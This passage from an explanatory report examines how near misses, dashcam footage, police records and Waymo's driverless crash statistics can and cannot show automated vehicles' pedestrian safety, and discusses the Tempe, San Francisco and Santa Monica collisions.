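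Liu and Feng also suggest reasoning about rare events from ordinary ones. People usually learn to drive in less than 100 hours, without experiencing most emergencies, so many examples may not be essential. Simulated pedestrians that learn to cross under human limits are a partial step toward this, because they can respond to situations that nobody recorded.

There is little direct evidence that simulated pedestrian encounters match real ones. The most detailed study, by Pu and colleagues, compares simulated conflicts mainly with the recordings they came from. The Michigan track tests used a real car, so its movements were realistic, but the dangerous traffic around it was virtual.

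A more convincing check would use an intersection that was not used to build the simulator. Researchers could use the simulator to predict how often close encounters occur there and how pedestrians respond, then film the intersection and compare. Bendplatz yielded roughly 12 pedestrian scenarios an hour, so about 25 hours of filming at a similar place would provide 300 for comparison. This would test the common encounters well but provide little evidence about collisions, which are so rare that researchers would have to look for them in records from whole cities and fleets.

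## What do near misses and collisions on public roads show about pedestrian safety?

Most datasets contain hardly any collisions with pedestrians, so researchers often count near misses instead, assuming that more near misses mean more collisions. Recordings of near misses show how a pedestrian and a vehicle get into danger, but they are a weak basis for estimating how many people are hit. Waymo's driverless taxis have now driven far enough for researchers to compare them directly with human drivers on pedestrian injuries, but not on pedestrian deaths.

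### What counts as a near miss

*Framework for a Conflict Typology Including Contributing Factors*, by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, uses the standards body ISO's definition of a conflict as a situation in which road users' paths lead to a crash, an evasive manoeuvre needed to avoid one, or unsafe closeness. By this definition, a car that passes 30 centimetres from a pedestrian is in a conflict even if neither reacts. Anyone applying the definition still has to decide how close is unsafe, usually by setting a limit on time to collision (TTC) or post-encroachment time (PET).

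Time to collision (TTC) is a prediction based on current motion, so it can change abruptly when a pedestrian speeds up or slows down. Suppose a car is 20 metres away at 8 metres per second, and a pedestrian is 4.5 metres from the middle of its path. If the pedestrian walks at 1 metre per second, the car will pass first and TTC is undefined. If the pedestrian breaks into a jog at 1.8 metres per second, the two are on a collision course and TTC is 2.5 seconds. Analysts usually take the smallest value in an encounter, and a single error in the tracked speed can produce that value.

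PET uses the paths people actually took, so it needs no forecast, but it also includes the effect of any emergency reaction. A driver who brakes hard and then waits for the pedestrian to cross can turn a dangerous encounter into one with a large PET. Encounters with a small PET can also be harmless, as in the many UDRIVE crossings where the driver braked only gently.

Neither measure includes the vehicle's speed, which largely determines how badly a pedestrian would be hurt. Seacrist, Douglas and colleagues (2020), in *Near crash characteristics among risky drivers using the SHRP2 naturalistic driving study*, graded conflicts with a vehicle ahead by the constant braking needed to avoid a crash:

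braking needed = (closing speed)² / (2 × distance)

The same formula applies to a pedestrian standing in the road. At a TTC of 2.5 seconds, a car travelling at 8 m/s has to brake at 1.6 m/s², and a car travelling at 14 m/s has to brake at 2.8 m/s². A tester who selects pedestrian near misses by TTC alone would treat the two cases as equally severe.

### How near-crashes differ from crashes

Some evidence suggests that crashes and near-crashes have similar causes. In the 100-Car Study, inattention contributed to most crashes and most near-crashes. Seacrist and colleagues compared 1,317 crashes with 4,818 near-crashes from SHRP 2 and found that drivers were doing something else, such as eating or using a phone, about equally often before each.

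The odds of someone making an evasive manoeuvre were 61 times higher in near-crashes than in crashes (95 per cent confidence interval 38 to 98). Part of this difference is inevitable, because Seacrist and colleagues define a near-crash as an event in which someone took evasive action. Drivers who braked also started earlier in near-crashes, measured by time to collision (TTC), although only 23 crashes had usable radar data for this comparison.

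The number of near-crashes per crash also varied greatly with driver age. The near-crash rates below include only events in which the driver made an obvious error.

| Driver's age | Near-crashes per million miles | Crashes per million miles | Near-crashes for each crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16–19 | 185.2 | 23.5 | 7.9 |
| 20–24 | 156.8 | 17.9 | 8.8 |
| 35–54 | 103.2 | 3.9 | 26 |
| 70 and over | 73.0 | 23.1 | 3.2 |

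The oldest drivers had the lowest near-crash rate of any age group but crashed about as often as teenagers. A low near-crash rate can mean that a driver rarely gets into danger or that the driver often fails to get out of it. The same is true of automated vehicles. If new software braked too late for pedestrians, some near-crashes would become crashes, and a developer who tracked only near-crashes would mistake the drop for an improvement.

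These comparisons cover all kinds of crash, and there are too few pedestrian events to repeat them for pedestrians alone. The published rates imply only about 85 near-crashes with pedestrians or cyclists in 22 million miles. Counting only drivers' errors also leaves out cases in which a pedestrian stepped out unexpectedly, which an automated vehicle must handle too.

An analysis of the 100-Car data, cited by Seacrist and colleagues, found that combining near-crashes with crashes made risk estimates more precise. But it also found that crashes and near-crashes differed in the number of contributing factors when the conflict was with a vehicle ahead.

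Kusano and colleagues separate the initiator of a conflict, who does something surprising, from the responder, who must react. Automated vehicles will meet the same surprising behaviour from pedestrians as human drivers do, so near misses involving human drivers are a reasonable source of examples of what pedestrians do. They are a much poorer guide to how an automated vehicle will fail, because a driver may react late because they are using a phone, while software may react late because it did not recognise an object.

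### Estimating collisions from near misses

Researchers can estimate the number of collisions from near misses alone by using extreme value theory, a branch of statistics. Hydrologists use it to estimate the height of a flood larger than any on record from the high water of ordinary years. Traffic researchers treat a collision as the extreme case of a close encounter, in which the time between the two road users falls to zero.

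One common version uses only encounters below a limit, such as a PET of 1.5 seconds. For each encounter, the analyst calculates how far PET fell below the limit, called the shortfall here. An encounter with a PET of 1.2 seconds has a shortfall of 0.3, and a collision has a shortfall of 1.5. The theory shows that, for a strict enough limit, the shortfalls nearly always follow a particular family of curves, the generalised Pareto distribution. The chance that a near miss becomes a collision is then:

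P = (1 + ξ × 1.5 / σ)^(−1/ξ)

Here σ sets the typical size of a shortfall, and ξ sets how quickly large shortfalls become rare. If ξ is zero, the formula becomes e^(−1.5/σ). If ξ is negative, shortfalls have a maximum, and if that maximum is below 1.5 seconds, the model implies that collisions never happen.

The result is extremely sensitive to ξ. In a made-up example, a crossing has 1,000 near misses a year and σ is 0.2 seconds.

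| ξ | Chance that a near miss is a collision | Expected collisions per year |
|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.055% | 0.55 |
| +0.2 | 1.0% | 10 |

Suppose researchers record 50 near misses there and know σ exactly. If the true value of ξ is zero, their estimate could fall between about −0.2 and +0.2, so they could not distinguish a crossing where nobody is ever hit from one with ten collisions a year. With 800 near misses, the range for ξ would narrow to about ±0.05, and the estimated number of collisions to between 0.08 and 1.7 a year, a twentyfold range. The 33 pedestrian scenarios at Bendplatz, which include gaps of up to 3 seconds, would be far too few.

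More recordings reduce this statistical uncertainty, but they don't test the method's assumption that collisions are simply closer versions of near misses. If people in most near misses see each other and react, but people in many collisions don't, the near misses contain little information about those collisions. The SHRP 2 comparison of evasive manoeuvres gives some reason to worry about this. The method is reasonable for comparing two designs of the same crossing, because any error in the assumption may affect both estimates similarly. Using it to prove that a vehicle's collision rate is below a required value is much harder to justify.

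### Collisions the police never record

A developer who wants to compare an automated vehicle with human drivers also needs a human collision rate. Police records are the usual source, but studies from around the world have found that these records include only 44 to 75 per cent of reportable pedestrian collisions. The outcome can determine whether a collision is recorded. If two pedestrians are each hit by a car at 8 miles per hour, and one falls and is injured while the other stays upright, only the first collision is likely to be recorded.

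Naturalistic recordings should fill this gap, because a camera records a contact whether or not anyone is hurt. Campolettano, Scanlon and Kusano tested this in *Refinements in Benchmarking for Vulnerable Road User Collisions*, using dashcams from the company Nexar in New York City. The cameras belonged to ride-hailing drivers, fleets and members of the public. Nexar identified possible collisions from video, sudden movements and drivers' reports, and the researchers checked each one on video.

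Nexar flagged 246 collisions with pedestrians between July 2020 and October 2024. Video showed contact in 194 of them, and 154 of those could have caused an injury. The researchers excluded the other 40 because the contact was trivial, such as a pedestrian putting their hands on the bonnet of a braking car. The median collision speed was 5.1 miles per hour, and no collision exceeded 21.7. At about 10 miles per hour, nearly everyone who is hit falls over, and below about 19, hitting the ground causes more than half of pedestrians' injuries.

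To calculate rates, the team used the two years with mileage data, which covered about 93 million miles on surface streets. Nexar's drivers spent more of their time in Queens than New York drivers in general, so the team weighted each borough by its share of the city's traffic.

| Collisions per million miles | Dashcams (95% interval) | Police reports |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians | 0.27 (0.08–0.53) | 0.90 |
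| Cyclists | 0.44 (0.23–0.77) | 0.45 |
| Motorcyclists | 0.36 (0.14–0.63) | 0.17 |

Campolettano and colleagues expected the dashcams to show more collisions than the police reports. For pedestrians, the dashcams showed less than a third as many, and the team concluded that the data cannot yet serve as a pedestrian benchmark. All three researchers work for Waymo, which would look better against a higher human rate, so rejecting the low rate favours the company. The decision is still sound, because a complete record of contacts cannot contain fewer collisions than the police know about for the same drivers.

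Nexar's drivers may not have been comparable with other New York drivers, since professional drivers may be more careful or work at different times of day. Nexar may also have missed collisions, because hitting a pedestrian at walking pace barely shakes a car. If Nexar's drivers hit pedestrians as often as other New York drivers, and the police recorded 44 to 75 per cent of collisions, the dashcams detected only about 13 to 23 per cent of their collisions with pedestrians. The SHRP 2 triggers had the same weakness on a much smaller scale.

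Even with a complete count of collisions, comparisons between cities depend on whether the count is divided by vehicle miles or by residents. In 2022, Los Angeles had about a third as many serious pedestrian collisions per vehicle mile as New York, and about 25 per cent fewer pedestrian deaths per vehicle mile. Per resident, however, Los Angeles had three times as many pedestrian deaths (4.0 per 100,000 people, compared with 1.3). New Yorkers walk much more, so each vehicle mile there includes more chances to hit someone. An automated vehicle that moved from New York to Los Angeles could therefore have fewer pedestrian collisions per mile without driving any better.

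### Seven injury collisions in 271 million miles

Waymo has by far the largest public record of driverless travel. By the end of June 2026, its vehicles had covered 271.3 million miles with no human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo's safety data page reports 7 collisions with a pedestrian in which somebody was reported injured. Waymo estimates that average human drivers would have had 93 such collisions over the same distance in the same areas, so by that estimate its vehicles had 93 per cent fewer.

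The human figure comes from police records and mileage data for the counties where the service runs, restricted to passenger vehicles on surface streets. Waymo adjusts it in two ways:

- It gives more weight to the parts of each city where its vehicles drive most, because dense areas have more crashes.
- It assumes that the police miss 32 per cent of injury crashes, a national estimate, and raises the human rate to compensate.

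Waymo's own count comes from crash reports that the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, requires operators of automated vehicles to file. The count includes collisions that were someone else's fault.

The comparison is fairly precise despite the small count of 7 collisions, because the 93 estimated for human drivers is much larger. If collisions occur independently, a count of 7 is compatible with a true average of about 3 to 14 over that distance. The reduction would then be between about 84 and 97 per cent, ignoring any error in the human figure. Without the correction for unreported injuries, human drivers would have had about 63 collisions and the reduction would still be 89 per cent. The estimate of 93 would have to be more than six times too high for the advantage to disappear.

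Waymo cannot adjust its comparison with human drivers for the time of day, because the public data give human mileage only as annual averages. Crashes are more common late at night, as are pedestrian deaths in the United States, so adjusting could shift the comparison in either direction, depending on when the taxis run. The page also leaves out incidents in which nothing touched the Waymo vehicle, to match the way police count vehicles. A pedestrian who fell while jumping out of its way would therefore not appear in either figure.

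The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) points out that driverless cars often travel empty, so fewer people can be hurt in a collision. Empty cars may lower Waymo's injury figures for crashes between vehicles, but this common criticism matters little for pedestrians, who are just as exposed whether or not the car carries anyone.

Researchers outside Waymo have reported a similar result for crashes in general. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), compared Waymo with human drivers in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin, counting only crashes that a person would typically report to the police. Waymo's crash rate was 68 per cent lower, according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026).

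Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) reports an 81 per cent reduction in injury crashes, close to the 82 per cent on Waymo's page. The reduction in all reportable crashes was 76 per cent in Phoenix and 35 per cent in San Francisco, while Waymo's rate in Austin was slightly higher than the human rate, on a small sample. The IIHS study supports Waymo's figures for injuries as a whole, but the pedestrian figure still depends mainly on the company's own analysis. Waymo publishes its list of crashes with the federal report numbers, so others can check it.

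### Which outcomes are too rare to judge

Waymo considers its mileage too small to support a conclusion about deaths. About 7,300 pedestrians died on US roads in 2023, and Americans drive about 3.2 trillion miles a year, which makes 2.3 deaths per billion miles. At that rate, human drivers would kill an average of 0.6 pedestrians over Waymo's 271 million miles, with a 54 per cent chance of killing none. A fleet would need to drive about 1.3 billion miles without a pedestrian death to show that it is safer than this average. Waymo added about 50 million miles between March and June 2026. At that pace it would need another five years, though its fleet is growing.

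The evidence on serious pedestrian injuries is borderline. Waymo recorded about 3 crashes that seriously injured or killed anyone, compared with about 58 expected from human drivers, but these figures don't show how many involved pedestrians. At the 2022 Los Angeles rate, human drivers would have had about 8 serious pedestrian collisions over Waymo's distance. The evidence of a reduction would be good if none of Waymo's 3 crashes involved a pedestrian but weak if all 3 did, especially as the calculation applies one city's rate to five. Waymo's count could also rise, because it classifies a case as "unknown" when it cannot obtain the police report.

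Waymo has to report minor collisions, even harmless ones, but there is not yet a reliable rate for human drivers to compare them with, even from the New York dashcam footage.

Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation and replaced a human driver with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. Using crash records ensures that each simulated case matters for safety, but Waymo tested its own software, and the other people in a reconstruction may not react as they would on the road.

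### Tempe, San Francisco and Santa Monica

Individual collisions can show what kind of situation a developer had overlooked, even when there are too few to calculate a rate.

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road away from any crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in 2019 that the automated system had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The system classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and discarded her earlier positions each time the category changed, so it failed to predict that she would cross its path. Its design did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. The person in the driver's seat, who was supposed to intervene, had been looking at a phone.

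Ordinary driving recordings, such as those from UDRIVE, often show people crossing away from crosswalks, but Uber's developers had left this behaviour out of the software's design. A test catalogue based on even a small amount of urban driving should have exposed the omission, so collecting more driving data would not have been the obvious remedy.

In a much more unusual collision in San Francisco on 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, and the taxi pulled over to the kerb, dragging her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits that month.

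A naturalistic dataset would be very unlikely to contain such an event, and a catalogue limited to encounters between one vehicle and one pedestrian would exclude it. Kusano and colleagues' typology describes a case like this as a chain of conflicts, each between two partners. The worst decision in San Francisco came when the collision seemed to be over, so the chain has to continue after the impact, and tests that end at contact cannot find this fault.

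On 23 January 2026, a Waymo vehicle hit a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, during the morning drop-off. The child had run into the road from behind a double-parked SUV and had minor injuries. Waymo said its vehicle braked from about 17 miles per hour to under 6 before contact, and estimated from a model that an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14. By the measure in the New York study, a pedestrian may stay upright when hit at the lower speed, but nearly everyone falls at the higher one.

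A child running out from behind a parked vehicle is a familiar danger, even if ordinary recordings contain few examples. Waymo has released a video in which a pedestrian runs out from behind a parked car and a Waymo taxi stops in time, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes*. Companies choose their best clips to release, so the video shows that the vehicle can stop in such a case but not how often it does.

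Waymo's comparison with an attentive driver also leaves out the choice of speed before the child appeared. A careful person might have driven past a school at drop-off time more slowly than 17 miles per hour. NHTSA opened an investigation into whether the vehicle had been cautious enough for the place and time of day. The benchmark on Waymo's data page can't be used to judge that, because it describes average drivers, including drunk and distracted ones. There is no crash rate for attentive drivers alone, because nobody knows how many miles they drive.

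### How far the record extends

Waymo's record is strong evidence that its vehicles have injured far fewer pedestrians than human drivers would have on the same city streets. The evidence is stronger for the five areas combined than for any one of them. Atlanta supplied only 8.6 million of the 271 million miles. If pedestrian collisions were spread evenly over the miles, human drivers would have had about 3 there, with about a 5 per cent chance of having none. Even a record of no pedestrian collisions in Atlanta would therefore be only modest evidence about safety in that city.

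The record also covers only the conditions in which the cars have driven. They use only city roads that Waymo has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026), and none of the five areas gets much snow. In a new city, pedestrians may cross differently and drivers may give way less often. Waymo argues that it should get similar results in new places because it applies the same procedures for approving new software everywhere. The similar reductions in injury crashes across its present cities, from 65 per cent in Los Angeles to 90 per cent in San Francisco, give this argument some support.

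New software is harder to judge from collisions. Waymo pools the miles driven by every version since the service began, because separating them would leave too few crashes to compare. In a quarter with 50 million miles, its past rate implies about 1.3 pedestrian injury collisions, compared with about 17 for human drivers. The company would notice within weeks if a new version were as dangerous as a human driver. But a version that doubled Waymo's past risk to pedestrians would cause about 2.6 collisions in the quarter, which would be hard to distinguish from chance.

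Near misses would be much more useful for this purpose. At the rates in the earlier driver studies, 271 million miles would include between about 1,300 and 73,000 safety-critical encounters with pedestrians, depending on the definition. Waymo's vehicles record their surroundings continuously, so the company could compare two versions on thousands of encounters instead of a few collisions. Outside researchers cannot make that comparison because Waymo's public data cover only crashes and mileage.

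These findings apply only to Waymo, the one company the IIHS study covered, although Tesla, among others, is also testing driverless cars. The researchers had to read crash descriptions one by one to decide which crashes were comparable with those of human drivers, and they warn that this will not work as fleets expand. IIHS wants a standard national system for reporting both the crashes and the mileage of automated vehicles. The present system is inconsistent from year to year. NHTSA dropped the postcode from its reporting form in June 2025 and restored it that September, which left a gap in the information researchers need to compare a crash with others in the same neighbourhood.
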